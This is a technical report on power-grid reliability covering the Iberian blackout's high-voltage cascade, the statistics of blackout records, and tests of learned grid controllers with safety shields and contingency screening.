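| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

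The first loss began when a generator's transformer tripped. The plants connected through it had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. The voltage then reached the thresholds at which other plants disconnect, and each disconnection removed more reactive power absorption. Small generators on local networks, including rooftop solar panels, disconnected too.

The grid had very little room for such a rise in voltage. The upper limit on the 400 kV network was 420 kV in Portugal and 435 kV in Spain. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* points out that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The voltage in Spain could therefore be within its permitted range but no more than about 1% below a level at which plants would start to disconnect.

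The three large losses add up to 2,010 MW in 20 seconds, well below ENTSO-E's reference loss of 3,000 MW. Engineers studying frequency alone would therefore have judged the losses survivable.

### Why cutting off customers did not help

Under-frequency relays disconnected customers in both countries, and POWER Magazine reports that this automatic load shedding worked as designed. But shedding load removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and also reduces the flow on the lines. In the example above, halving a line's flow would leave another 281 megavars on the grid. Load shedding could therefore support the frequency while making the excess voltage worse.

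ENTSO-E concludes that load shedding could not stop the blackout because the cause was excessive voltage. The panel recommends changing the automatic defences to account for fast voltage changes. Engineers could have tested every load-shedding relay in Spain and found nothing wrong. Only simulating a collapse from high voltage would have revealed the problem, and nobody had yet seen such a collapse in continental Europe.

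### Missing recordings and the panel's simulations

The panel could not establish why some of the plants disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners of those plants had no fault recordings to provide. Many events also happened within a very short time, and some recorders' clocks were not accurate enough to put them in order. The panel had to estimate the size of some losses and warned that its sequence of events may leave out others.

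Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports that the panel got the data it needed from Portugal and France in good time, but had serious difficulty getting it from several network companies and generators in Spain. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, there were also too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the oscillations fully.

POWER Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This is probably right, because the basic mechanism is well understood and the recorded rise in voltage fits it. The gaps in the recordings make it harder to say how large the reserves would have had to be. That depends on the voltage at which each plant would have disconnected, and for plants without recordings the investigators had to rely on assumed or reported settings. As in 1996, several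 sets of assumptions might reproduce the same event but lead to different recommendations for how much new equipment to install.

### Compliance, models and requirements

According to the Iberian findings, some equipment broke a rule and some followed a rule that was inadequate. Engineers need different evidence to find each kind of problem, and both differ from an error in a model.

| Failure | Examples | How engineers could find it beforehand |
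|---|---|---|
| Compliance: equipment does not meet a rule | Spanish generators that missed the 75% rule, and protection settings that differed from requirements | Inspect settings and compare routine recordings with the rule |
| Model: a simulation does not match the equipment | The direct-current link and steam governors in 1996, and many inverters at Odessa | Play recordings into the model, then try it on new events |
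| Requirement: equipment meets a rule that is not good enough | Spain's fixed power factors and its 435 kV limit, and data centres with no duty to ride through a dip | Simulate a grid on which everyone does the least that the rules allow |

The categories can overlap. ENTSO-E reports that many protection settings either diverged from requirements or did not suit the system's needs, and its presentation does not give separate counts for the two. If a setting breaks a rule, a planner who assumes compliance will also have a wrong model. Correcting the model would reveal the danger, but the plant would still disconnect too early until its owner changed the setting.

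ENTSO-E's presentation does not list a faulty planning model among the causes, although the panel recommends better modelling of oscillations. Even with a perfect model, planners who checked only that voltages stayed below 435 kV would have approved operating states in which a small further rise could start the cascade.

The same applies to a learned controller, because its designers would normally take the limits used in training and testing from the grid's rules. In Spain, a controller that held the voltage at 434 kV would have passed every such test, even though some generators could disconnect at 435 kV.

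## What decades of outage and blackout records show

Engineers can discover a wrong model or an inadequate rule from a recording of one disturbance, but they need many years of records to estimate how often grids fail. Such records are plentiful for individual lines and power plants, but large blackouts are so rare that even two decades of data leave their frequency and total cost uncertain.

### What the records count and omit

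NERC's *2025 State of Reliability*, which reviews the grid's operation in 2024, draws on separate databases for transmission equipment, power plants and protection relays. Other records cover large disturbances and interruptions to customers.

| Record | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission outage database | Outages of high-voltage lines and transformers | Local networks |
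| Generator outage database | Outages of conventional units above 20 MW and of larger wind and solar plants | Small plants, such as rooftop solar |
| Relay misoperation database | Relays that acted wrongly or failed to act | Wrong settings that no disturbance has yet exposed |
| Customer interruption indices | How often, and for how long, the average customer loses power | In many cases, the largest events |
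| National disturbance lists | Events that cut off at least 300 MW or 50,000 customers, among other criteria | Most local outages and near misses |

The generator database covered 5,840 conventional units in 2024, so a change in their average failure rate soon becomes visible. The forced outage rate is roughly the share of conventional capacity that is unavailable because of unplanned failures. It had normally been 7 to 8% but rose to 9.2% in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's latest *State of Reliability* report. Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants caused most of the increase. NERC points out that most large coal units are over 40 years old and that neither type of plant was built for the frequent starts and stops many now make (Utility Dive, 2026).

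The usual measure of how often customers lose power is SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, which divides the number of customer interruptions in a year by the number of customers. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, put the American figure at about 1.2 or 1.3. The large disturbances on NERC's list from 1984 to 2006 contributed only about 0.05, or 4% of the total. A blackout that hits a tenth of all customers once in 20 years adds an average of 0.005 a year to the index. If such blackouts became twice as frequent, the index would rise by another 0.005, or about 0.4%, which is too small a change to notice.

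Many organisations exclude extreme events from their reliability indices because a single one can dominate an annual average. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) advise against this because it removes the events that matter most for the risk of large blackouts.

Most of 1998 is missing from NERC's disturbance list, and the blackout of August 2003 appears as six separate reports. Companies have to file before they know the full extent of the damage, so Carreras and colleagues replaced the recorded sizes of four large western blackouts with higher figures from later accounts.

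### How much rarer the largest blackouts are

If components failed independently, the probability of a blackout would fall roughly exponentially with its size, and the largest blackouts would practically never happen. The records show a much slower decline. Above some minimum size, the probability that a blackout exceeds x megawatts is roughly proportional to

x^(−α).

Statisticians call this a power law. With α = 1, a blackout ten times larger is ten times rarer.

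Carreras, Newman and colleagues found such a pattern in 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 (*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System*, 2004). Weather triggered about half of them, and excluding those barely changed the distribution. Hines and colleagues later used NERC's list up to 2006. They merged 933 reports into 856 events, then removed voluntary reductions in demand and events of unknown size, which left 547 blackouts. They also scaled up older blackouts to account for growth in demand. The 2016 study covered the same years without this scaling and treated the western and eastern grids separately.

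| Study | Grid | Blackouts included in the fit | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hines and colleagues | North America | Above 1,012 MW | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Carreras and colleagues (2016) | North America | Above 850 MW | 1.16 ± 0.10 |
| The same | Western | Above 260 MW | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| The same | Eastern | Above 245 MW | 0.82 ± 0.06 |

The eastern data fit a power law poorly, so the last figure is the least reliable. But α is close to 1 in all four rows, which matters for risk.

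### Why a short record misses much of the risk

Take an invented grid with α = 1 that has ten blackouts a year above 100 MW, one a year above 1,000 MW, and one every ten years above 10,000 MW. Nothing exceeds 100,000 MW. The yearly rate of blackouts above x megawatts is then 1,000/x, and the expected loss from blackouts between sizes a and b is

∫ x × (1,000/x²) dx = 1,000 × ln(b/a) megawatts a year.

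| Size of blackout | Number a year | Average size | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,000 MW | 9 | 256 MW | 2,303 MW |
| 1,000–10,000 MW | 0.9 | 2,558 MW | 2,303 MW |
| 10,000–100,000 MW | 0.09 | 25,584 MW | 2,303 MW |

A five-year record has a 64% chance of containing no blackout from the last row, in which case an estimate based on it will leave out a third of the expected loss. If the record contains one such blackout of average size, the estimated loss from blackouts in that row will be about 5,100 MW a year, more than twice the true figure.

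Real blackout sizes vary just as widely. Carreras and colleagues estimated that western blackouts above 100 MW averaged about 1,500 MW, with a standard deviation of 4,500 MW. With about five such blackouts a year, even a ten-year average would be within 500 MW of the true mean only slightly more than half the time.

They also compared the risk from western blackouts above 1,000 MW with that from blackouts of 100 to 1,000 MW. Assuming that cost grows as size to the power 1.5, the risk was about 700 units of cost for the larger blackouts and 60 for the smaller ones. The exponent of 1.5 is based on the assumption that larger blackouts last longer. Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration, but their data on duration were poor. If cost is proportional to size, the comparison becomes 8 to 3, so the larger blackouts still carry more of the risk, but by a much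 smaller ratio. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole western grid raised the estimate of 700 almost fivefold, to 3,300.

### Disagreements over trend and cause

The number of reported blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from a median of 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards. Some researchers concluded that the grid was becoming less reliable, but Hines and colleagues suspected that companies had become more likely to report smaller events. When they counted only blackouts above 300 MW, adjusted for demand, and left out natural disasters, they did not find enough evidence of an increase, but they could rule out a decrease, despite two decades of better computers and control equipment.

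The causes are harder to establish. Carreras and colleagues proposed in 2004 that the grid organises itself near its limits. Growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts become more common, and companies respond with upgrades that restore some of it. They compared this with a sandpile that grows grain by grain and sheds avalanches of all sizes, which physicists call self-organised criticality. In a computer model of a sandpile, the distribution of avalanche sizes was very similar to that of blackout sizes.

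Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this explanation. They found seasonal patterns in 19 years of data, and more long gaps between blackouts than a purely random process would produce. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that random triggers fit the gaps well if the average trigger rate drifts slowly over the years. They added that the timing of triggers cannot show whether a grid is self-organised, because triggers come from outside it.

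This answers the objection but leaves little positive evidence for the theory, because other mechanisms can also produce power laws. The theory also predicts that past blackouts influence later ones, but the longer record supported this less than the first did. On a scale where 0.5 means no such influence, the 2004 study found values close to 0.6. The later study found about 0.6 in the east but only 0.46 to 0.53 in the west.

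If the theory is right, a better controller may reduce blackouts at first, but growing demand may then use up the spare capacity the controller created.

### Generators that fail together

Winter storms have disabled many generators at once, although planners have traditionally assumed that generators fail independently and at the same rate all year. Extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas in February 2021, and another winter storm disabled plants over much of the eastern United States in December 2022. Official inquiries found frozen equipment and interrupted gas supplies among the main causes.

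According to NERC, North American operators cut off customers for lack of supply during 71 hours in 2021, 56.5 hours in 2022, none in 2023 and 0.4 in 2024. About 91% of the energy customers went without over those four years was in 2021. An engineer with only the 2023 and 2024 records would have concluded that such shortages hardly ever happen. (NERC's energy figure for 2020 implies an average cut of nearly 38,000 MW for 22 hours, which is larger than any western blackout on the 1984–2006 list and is probably an error.)

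An annual outage rate does not show whether outages cluster in cold weather. Suppose a grid has 500 equal units, each out of service 9.2% of the time. If they fail independently, 46 are out on average, and the chance that more than 78 are out at any given moment is about two in a million. Now suppose each unit has a 25% chance of being out in the coldest 1% of hours and a 9.04% chance otherwise. The annual rate is still 9.2%, but an average of 125 units are out in the coldest hours, when heating demand is highest.

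The two measures can move in opposite directions. The annual outage rate of conventional plants rose in 2025, but the American Public Power Association reports that these plants performed better than before in the hardest winter week.

Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, credits better preparation and transfers of power between regions with helping to avoid planned blackouts. But T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026 Arctic Cold* (2026) reports that the outages were similar in size to those of January 2025 and smaller only than those in earlier storms. Federal emergency orders also made extra supply available, so the winter does not show how well the preparations worked on their own.

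### How long it would take to notice a doubled blackout rate

Suppose a region has had one large blackout every 20 years on average, and a new controller raises the rate to one every 10 years. Assume that blackouts occur at random and that engineers know the old rate exactly. They want a rule that detects the change about 80% of the time and raises a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

They would have to wait about 180 years. By then they would expect 9 blackouts at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If they raise the alarm at 15 or more blackouts, they have a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting the change. If they also had to estimate the old rate from records, they would need about 360 years of data from before the change and another 360 from after it.

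Ten years without a large blackout would be weak evidence that the rate had not doubled, because that has a 61% chance of happening at the old rate and a 37% chance at the doubled rate. A blackout in the controller's first year would also be weak evidence. It would raise a 50% probability that the rate had doubled to only about 66%. Investigators would learn far more by working out whether the controller had contributed to that blackout.

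Ten similar regions could together reach the same count in 18 years if their blackouts were independent. But a shared software fault could affect all ten on the same day, and neighbouring regions on one interconnection can black out together. Engineers would also update the controller many times in 18 years, and the grid would change too.

If a controller runs only part of the time, the time of day also matters. Hines and colleagues found that blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent between 15:00 and 19:00 as between 23:00 and 02:00. A controller trialled at night would therefore accumulate hours quickly but be exposed to few dangerous conditions.

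### Near misses and limit violations

Engineers can get results sooner by counting precursors, lesser events that might lead to a large blackout. These include relay errors, limit violations, smaller blackouts and energy emergency alerts at the highest level. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, defines that level as one where cutting off customers is imminent or under way. The data from 1984 to 2006 show about 1.2 blackouts above 1,000 MW a year in the western grid, so the same test would detect a doubling of that rate in about seven and a half years.

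How much precursors can reveal depends on their link to large blackouts. If r precursors occur each year and each has a probability q of becoming a large blackout, then

rate of large blackouts = r × q.

If a grid has r = 20 precursors a year, and each has a q = 1/400 chance of becoming a large blackout, it will average one large blackout every 20 years. Engineers counting precursors could detect a controller that doubled r in under six months. If the controller doubled q instead, the number of precursors would not change, and engineers would have to wait about 180 years for enough large blackouts to detect the difference.

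A controller could also reduce precursors while making large blackouts more frequent. Suppose it prevents half of the violations by keeping the grid just inside its limits, but leaves so little margin that each remaining violation is four times as likely to spread. Precursors then fall to 10 a year, but large blackouts become twice as frequent. Carreras and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay.

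The January 2024 cold spell shows how hard q is to estimate. NERC attributes five of the highest-level alerts directly to the cold, but operators did not have to cut off any customers. Five alerts without customer cutoffs are consistent with a q of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Two years later, NERC's chief executive described Winter Storm Fern to Congress as a close call, even though many operating measures were improving (Robb, 2026).

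A better precursor would measure how readily failures spread. Carreras and colleagues suggest using m, the average number of further line outages that each outage causes, which a large utility can estimate from one year of data. If m is below 1, one initial outage leads on average to 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) outages in total, which is 2 when m = 0.5 and 5 when m = 0.8. A utility might therefore detect that a controller had made cascades more likely to spread long before it caused a large blackout.

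But the estimate comes mostly from small cascades, and large ones may spread differently. The Iberian blackout spread mainly through power plants disconnecting on high voltage. Some plants could disconnect when the voltage was at the permitted limit, so counting line outages or voltage violations might have given little warning. Engineers can partly make up for this by taking the operating state from each recorded near miss and simulating what would have happened if one more component had failed. This gives an estimate of q within months, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

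## What has been tested of learned grid controllers

Blackout records build up too slowly for anyone to judge a newly trained controller by them. The evidence on learned controllers comes mostly from stored data and simulated grids, with a few short trials on real equipment.

### Tools that advise and controllers that act

A controller needs much stronger evidence than a forecasting model because it acts on the grid directly. If it opens a line, the grid changes before anyone can object. A forecast of tomorrow's wind power affects the grid only when an operator or a scheduling program uses it, and either may catch an implausible figure first.

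Yu (2026), the British government's "AI Champion" for clean energy, reported in *Interim AI Adoption Plan* that companies in Britain were already using AI for forecasting, maintenance and planning in June 2026. The plan drew on more than 80 survey responses and over 40 expert interviews. RAND reports that customers have started using software that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings.

| Use of AI | Who or what acts on the result | Status in 2026 |
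|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and renewable output | Operators and scheduling software | In service |
| Choosing which equipment to maintain | Maintenance crews | In service |
| Planning new lines and connections | Planners | In service |
| Adjusting heating and cooling in large buildings | The software, at one customer's site | Coming into service |
| Cutting a data centre's power on request | The software, at one customer's site | Trials |
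| Switching lines and changing generator output | The software, on the grid itself | Mostly simulation |

Yu's respondents also said that current uses include tools that help control and operate the grid. Yu does not say how many of these tools act without an operator's approval, and describes autonomous operation as "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". Many promising applications are still in trials, partly because a single company bears the cost and risk while the whole system would benefit.

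### Accuracy on stored data

The easiest test of a learned tool is to compare its outputs with known answers in stored data it was not trained on. Xie finds that research on AI in power systems still relies heavily on such offline tests and on a narrow range of simulations. Many studies report accuracy or cost savings without assessing how the errors would affect voltage, frequency or reserves. They also tend to neglect network changes, communication delays, failed sensors and rare equipment losses. These weaknesses are probably common, but Xie's review is a narrative one and doesn't count how many studies have them.

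Offline accuracy is a good measure of a forecast, provided the errors don't cluster on the days when the grid is under most strain, but it is much less useful for a controller, because a controller's decisions determine the situations it meets next. A neural network trained to copy human operators might match their decisions in 99% of stored cases. If it then makes 288 decisions a day and its errors are independent, it has about a 5.5% chance (0.99²⁸⁸) of getting through a day without an error. Many of those errors will be harmless, but a serious one may leave the grid in a state that the operators never allowed to arise. The stored data contains no example of what to do in that state, so the 99% figure no longer applies.

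### Training by trial and error

To find such problems, engineers need a simulated grid that responds to the controller. Much of the research on learned switching uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) uses it to provide a standard set of 39 training tasks, built with contributors from French, British and German grid operators.

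At each five-minute step, the controller receives the state of the simulated grid, including generator outputs, demands, line loadings and how the equipment is connected. It then chooses an action. The simulator solves the power-flow equations for the new arrangement, updates demand and weather for the next step, and returns a new state and a reward.

One kind of action is switching, which works because power divides among parallel routes in inverse proportion to their reactance. Suppose two routes together carry 600 MW into a city, and the first has half the reactance of the second. The first then carries 400 MW and the second 200 MW, so if each can carry only 350 MW, the first is overloaded. Substations usually have two sets of metal bars to which lines, generators and customers can connect, and moving a few connections from one set to the other may send the power through an extra stretch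 of line. If this raises the first route's reactance by half, the flows become 343 and 257 MW, which removes the overload and costs almost nothing.

The other kind is redispatch, which changes the output of power plants. In this example, a plant outside the city would have to produce 75 MW less, and a more expensive plant inside the city would have to replace that power.

Switching costs little, but there are many options. Marchesini and colleagues' smallest grid has a substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers, which allows 55 switching actions. One substation on their larger grids can have more than 65,000 arrangements. They therefore ranked the actions in advance by how long the grid survived after each one and, in the easiest version of the task, gave the controllers only the top 50.

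The reward at each step is

R = α × R_survive + β × R_overload + η × R_cost.

R_survive is a small constant for every step without a blackout. R_overload rises with the spare capacity on the lines and falls when lines are overloaded or disconnected. R_cost is a penalty for redispatch and wasted energy. The designers choose the weights α, β and η. Training then adjusts the neural network to increase the expected value of

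Σ γᵗ × R,

where t counts the steps from now and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 12 hours ahead counts for 24% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a week ahead for practically nothing. Training would then do little to discourage an action that causes a blackout a week later.

Each run of the simulation, called an episode, lasts a month unless a blackout ends it. Lines go out for maintenance, and in some tasks a simulated "opponent" also disconnects them without warning. A line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects automatically.

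The reward is in effect the controller's specification, so a controller can score well while neglecting anything the reward omits. None of the reward's three terms concerns voltage, and voltage problems drove the Iberian blackout.

### The competitions of 2019 to 2021

RTE and its partners first used the simulator for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the seven best entrants in the first competition all beat the organisers' simple baselines, and that reinforcement learning did best. The final test used ten secret scenarios. The grid had only 20 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), and the winning neural network first learned to imitate good decisions, then improved by trial and error.

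*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes two much harder contests from 2020, each with 24 test weeks. In the first, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The second tested entries on unfamiliar shares of renewable energy. An entry scored 0 if it did no better than a controller that never acts, and 80 if it finished every week without a blackout. No entry earned any of the remaining 20 points, which were for reducing costs. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both contests, with 59.3 and 51.1 points.

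In the contest with the opponent, every entry failed to finish the same nine of the 24 weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the renewable-energy contest, every entry failed to finish the same seven weeks, all with renewable shares of about 27% or 32%, at or just beyond the upper end of the 10–30% range used in training. Even if an entry had finished all 24 weeks, its chance of a blackout in each such week could still have been as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

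It is also unclear how much of the success came from learning. A program with no learned parts came second in the renewable-energy contest, with 49.3 points. It chose switching actions by simulating options from a list of 200. All top ten entries in both contests simulated candidate actions before choosing one, and the teams added hand-written rules, such as acting only when a line was close to its limit.

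Agents trained in easier conditions coped badly with harder ones. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) tested an agent from an earlier contest that had no opponent. When the agent faced an opponent, its score fell much more steeply than those of agents trained with one.

In the 2021 contest, agents also had to warn a human operator when they expected trouble. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 scenarios and failed in the other eight, seven of which were the same for both. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared fewer than three on average. Using one agent as a backup for the other would have prevented a blackout in at most one more scenario. Knight and Leveson found that conventional programs written by different people also tended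 to fail in the same cases.

Researchers still build on these contests. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses an adapted version of the 2023 winner as its baseline on a 118-bus grid. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) gives individual lines their own learned agents, coordinated by a learned manager, and reports better results than a standard baseline. Both studies tested their controllers in the Grid2Op simulator, so an error in it could affect all of this work.

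### Month-long tests in RL2Grid

Competition entries are highly specialised, so they don't show how well ordinary training methods perform. Marchesini and colleagues tested several widely used methods and measured the survival rate, the average share of the month that the grid stayed in operation. They also tried adding one of two hand-written rules. One rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The other uses those periods to return the grid to its original arrangement.

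The table shows the best result for each grid with the easiest set of switching actions.

| Simulated grid | Learning alone | With a hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, with maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and an opponent | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, an opponent and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

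A rate of 0.29 means that the grid lasted about nine days on average. Even 0.99 is poor for a real grid. If blackouts come halfway through the month on average, a rate of 0.99 implies one blackout every 50 months, or about one every four years, on a small grid with no unexpected line losses. Controllers that used only redispatch did worse, with a best rate of 0.25.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a controller with safety constraints on the smallest grid. It survived for less time and had more severe overloads than the unconstrained controllers. They suspect that the constraints made the training problem too hard for the method. Including a limit in training therefore doesn't ensure that the controller respects it. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, designed the structure of their network to satisfy a stability condition.

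Each run had at most 48 hours of computing time and used general-purpose methods, so these figures don't show the best that learning can achieve. But the simulated grids are also easier than real ones. They use synthetic data and have at most 118 substations, while an operator such as RTE may have to manage thousands of buses. The tasks include random line losses but don't check the N-1 criterion.

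Grid2Op leaves out even more by calculating a new steady flow only once every five minutes, so it doesn't simulate generators falling out of sync or the frequency dipping between steps. The whole collapse in the Iberian blackout would have fitted between two steps, since 27 seconds passed from the first large loss of generation to the failure of the last link to France.

### A shield that checks each action

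Engineers can add a runtime shield to a learned controller. The shield is a separate program that blocks or replaces an action if it predicts that the action would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) presents one built for Grid2Op. When the controller proposes an action, the shield simulates the next step and calculates the flow on each line as a share of the line's capacity. If the highest share is too large, the shield replaces the action with a safer one, which may be to do nothing.

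Malik combined the shield with a two-level controller. The learned upper level chooses a general change to the network, and the lower level checks it and carries it out. In the main stress test, a line on the 14-bus grid failed, and each run ended after 200 steps or at a blackout. If the steps were the usual five minutes, a full run covered less than 17 hours. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

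| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without a shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with a shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped the simple controller. It hardly ever intervened with the two-level controller, so most of that controller's advantage probably came from its design or its choice of actions. Malik doesn't report results for the two-level controller without the shield in this test.

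Malik describes safety as something the shield always enforces, but the peak loading of 114% contradicts this. A shield can block a bad action but can't prevent the loss of a line. If that loss overloads another line and no available option, including doing nothing, can relieve it, the shield can't keep the loading within the limit.

Malik also tested the controllers, which had been trained only on the 14-bus grid, on a larger grid. All four versions survived all 200 steps, including the simple controller with no shield. The simple controller's peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full design and 98% for the two-level controller without a shield. The test was too easy to show any survival benefit from the shield. On another grid not used in training, the full design survived for an average of 190 steps over 20 runs, so at least one run ended early.

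These results need independent confirmation. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures. It gives the loading limit as 100% in one place and 98% in another. It also describes the large grid as having 118 buses and 59 lines, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

### Errors that the shield inherits

A shield's prediction can be wrong if its model of the grid is inaccurate. Suppose three parallel lines carry a total of 750 MW, each can carry 400 MW, and all three have equal reactance in the shield's model. The controller proposes opening one of them for maintenance. The model predicts 375 MW on each of the others, or 94% of capacity, so the shield allows the action. But if one of the remaining lines has a reactance 20% lower than recorded, it will carry 417 MW, or 104% of capacity.

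Malik's tests could not reveal this kind of mistake because the shield made its predictions with the same simulated grid on which the controller then acted. Its predictions could be wrong about the next change in demand, but not about the lines. Malik acknowledges that a shield on a real grid would need a fast and reliable model or cautious approximations. Engineers can sometimes detect such an error beforehand from measurements. In the example, with all three lines in service, the line with the wrong record would already carry 288 MW instead of the expected 250 MW.

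Even with a perfect model, this shield would not enforce the N-1 criterion, because it checks the flows after the action but not after the next equipment failure. With one of the three lines open, the loss of another would put all 750 MW on the remaining line, which has a capacity of 400 MW.

### Deciding which line losses to calculate in full

To enforce the N-1 criterion, a shield would have to simulate the loss of every line after each proposed action. Engineers often save time by using a quick linear formula to estimate which losses are dangerous and running the full power-flow calculation only for those. Manoharan (2026), of EPRI, warns in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* that a new controller may take the grid into operating states where the formula is wrong. The formula's good results with the previous controller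 would not show that it is reliable with the new one. Manoharan proposes testing the formula on a random sample at every decision.

The formula gives each possible line loss a danger score. The computer then picks some losses at random and calculates their effects in full. It uses these results to look for a cut-off score below which it can rely on the formula and skip the remaining calculations. It starts with the lowest scores and raises the cut-off for as long as the sample supports the claim that at most 15% of the losses below it would overload another line. It then runs the full calculation for every loss above the cut-off.

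The statistics are similar to those of the zero-failure bound. If more than 15% of the losses below the cut-off were dangerous, the probability that a random sample of n contained no dangerous ones would be less than 0.85ⁿ. This first falls below 10% at n = 15, so finding no dangerous losses in a sample of 15 gives 90% confidence that at most 15% are dangerous. The program also tries eight sample sizes and, after seeing the results, picks the one that requires the least work. To allow for this, it divides the 10% limit by eight, to 1.25%, which raises the minimum sample to 27.

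The sample comes from the operating state the controller has just proposed, so the guarantee holds however much that state differs from past ones. The earlier bound of 3w/n requires engineers to know how different the tests are from actual use. If the formula is useless, the computer calculates nearly everything in full, which takes longer but is still safe. The screen in these experiments was a fixed formula, but a neural network could replace it under the same guarantee.

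Manoharan tested the method on three simulated grids with varying levels of demand.

| Test grid | Line losses considered | Dangerous among all | Dangerous among those trusted | Share calculated in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | About 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | About 1,749 | 34% | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

For the last entry, the paper reports that the formula without any sampling skipped 99% of the calculations on the same grid, and that 33.5% of the skipped losses were dangerous. The formula therefore hardly separated dangerous losses from safe ones. Adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. A cut-off based on past data did worse, with 67% of the skipped losses dangerous.

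Manoharan also tested a change of controller on the 300-bus grid, replacing a simpler dispatch rule with a program that minimised cost without considering line losses. The share of dangerous losses rose from 30% to 61%. With a cut-off based on the old rule, 16.6% of the trusted losses were dangerous, slightly over the 15% limit. With fresh samples, the figure was 4.3%, but the computer had to calculate 84% of the losses in full. Neither controller was learned, and Manoharan leaves testing a learned controller for future work.

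The guarantee is much weaker than the N-1 criterion, which allows no dangerous losses. If the computer skips 200 losses, up to 30 of them could be dangerous without exceeding the 15% limit. In the main test on the 300-bus grid, an average of about one dangerous loss per operating state went unchecked. The guarantee may also fail at up to 10% of decisions, or about 29 a day for a controller that acts every five minutes, although it failed far less often in the experiments. It covers only overloaded lines, not voltage.

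A stricter limit removes much of the benefit. At 1%, the computer had to calculate every loss on the two smaller grids and 76% on the largest. Calculating every loss may be fast enough anyway. Checking all 268 losses on the 300-bus grid took about 3 seconds, which the method reduced to 0.8 seconds. For one decision every five minutes, it would be simpler and safer to check everything. The method becomes useful on larger grids, or when a controller compares a hundred possible actions, which would take five minutes to check in full.

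### When several operators use AI

Shields and screening methods usually protect against the mistakes of one controller, but a large grid has many operators. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while increasing the number of operators that had AI. The grid performed well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold", and then its performance began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to interpret these unexpected actions and to respond as the grid's performance began to fluctuate.

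RAND's summary leaves out how large the decline was, how many operators made up the critical mass and how detailed the simulated grid was. It shows that controllers which work well alone may interact badly, but not how likely this is on a real grid.

Even identical controllers can reach a critical mass. In the earlier example of ten batteries, the frequency began to swing only once the tenth was connected. Several controllers could similarly overcorrect the flow on a shared line if each ignored what the others were doing.

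Designers can reduce this risk by training controllers together, as Fabrizio and colleagues did with the agents for different lines. Companies that buy their controllers from competing suppliers can't easily train them together.

### Trials on real equipment

Some learned or partly learned software is now moving from simulations to control rooms and customers' sites. Yu names Project Volta, the National Energy System Operator's work on AI for its control room in Britain, but reports no test results from it. An advisory system would fit the expectations of Marot and colleagues, who organised the early competitions and envisaged assistants for human operators rather than fully autonomous control.

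National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes a five-day trial, held in London in December 2025, of software that reduces a data centre's power use on request. Emerald AI's software managed a cluster of 96 Nvidia processors at a data centre run by Nebius. The partners sent it more than 200 simulated grid events and report that it reduced power to the requested level every time while critical computing work continued as normal. The largest reduction was 40%, and the longest requests lasted 10 hours. In a simulated emergency, the cluster cut its power by 30% in about 30 seconds.

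The power reductions were real, so the trial is stronger evidence than another simulation. But all the figures come from organisations involved in the trial, and two of them, National Grid and Nvidia, have invested in Emerald AI through their venture arms. For the full results, National Grid refers readers to a white paper by Emerald AI rather than a peer-reviewed study. The announcement calls the software AI without explaining how it makes decisions, so the trial may be weak evidence about learned controllers.

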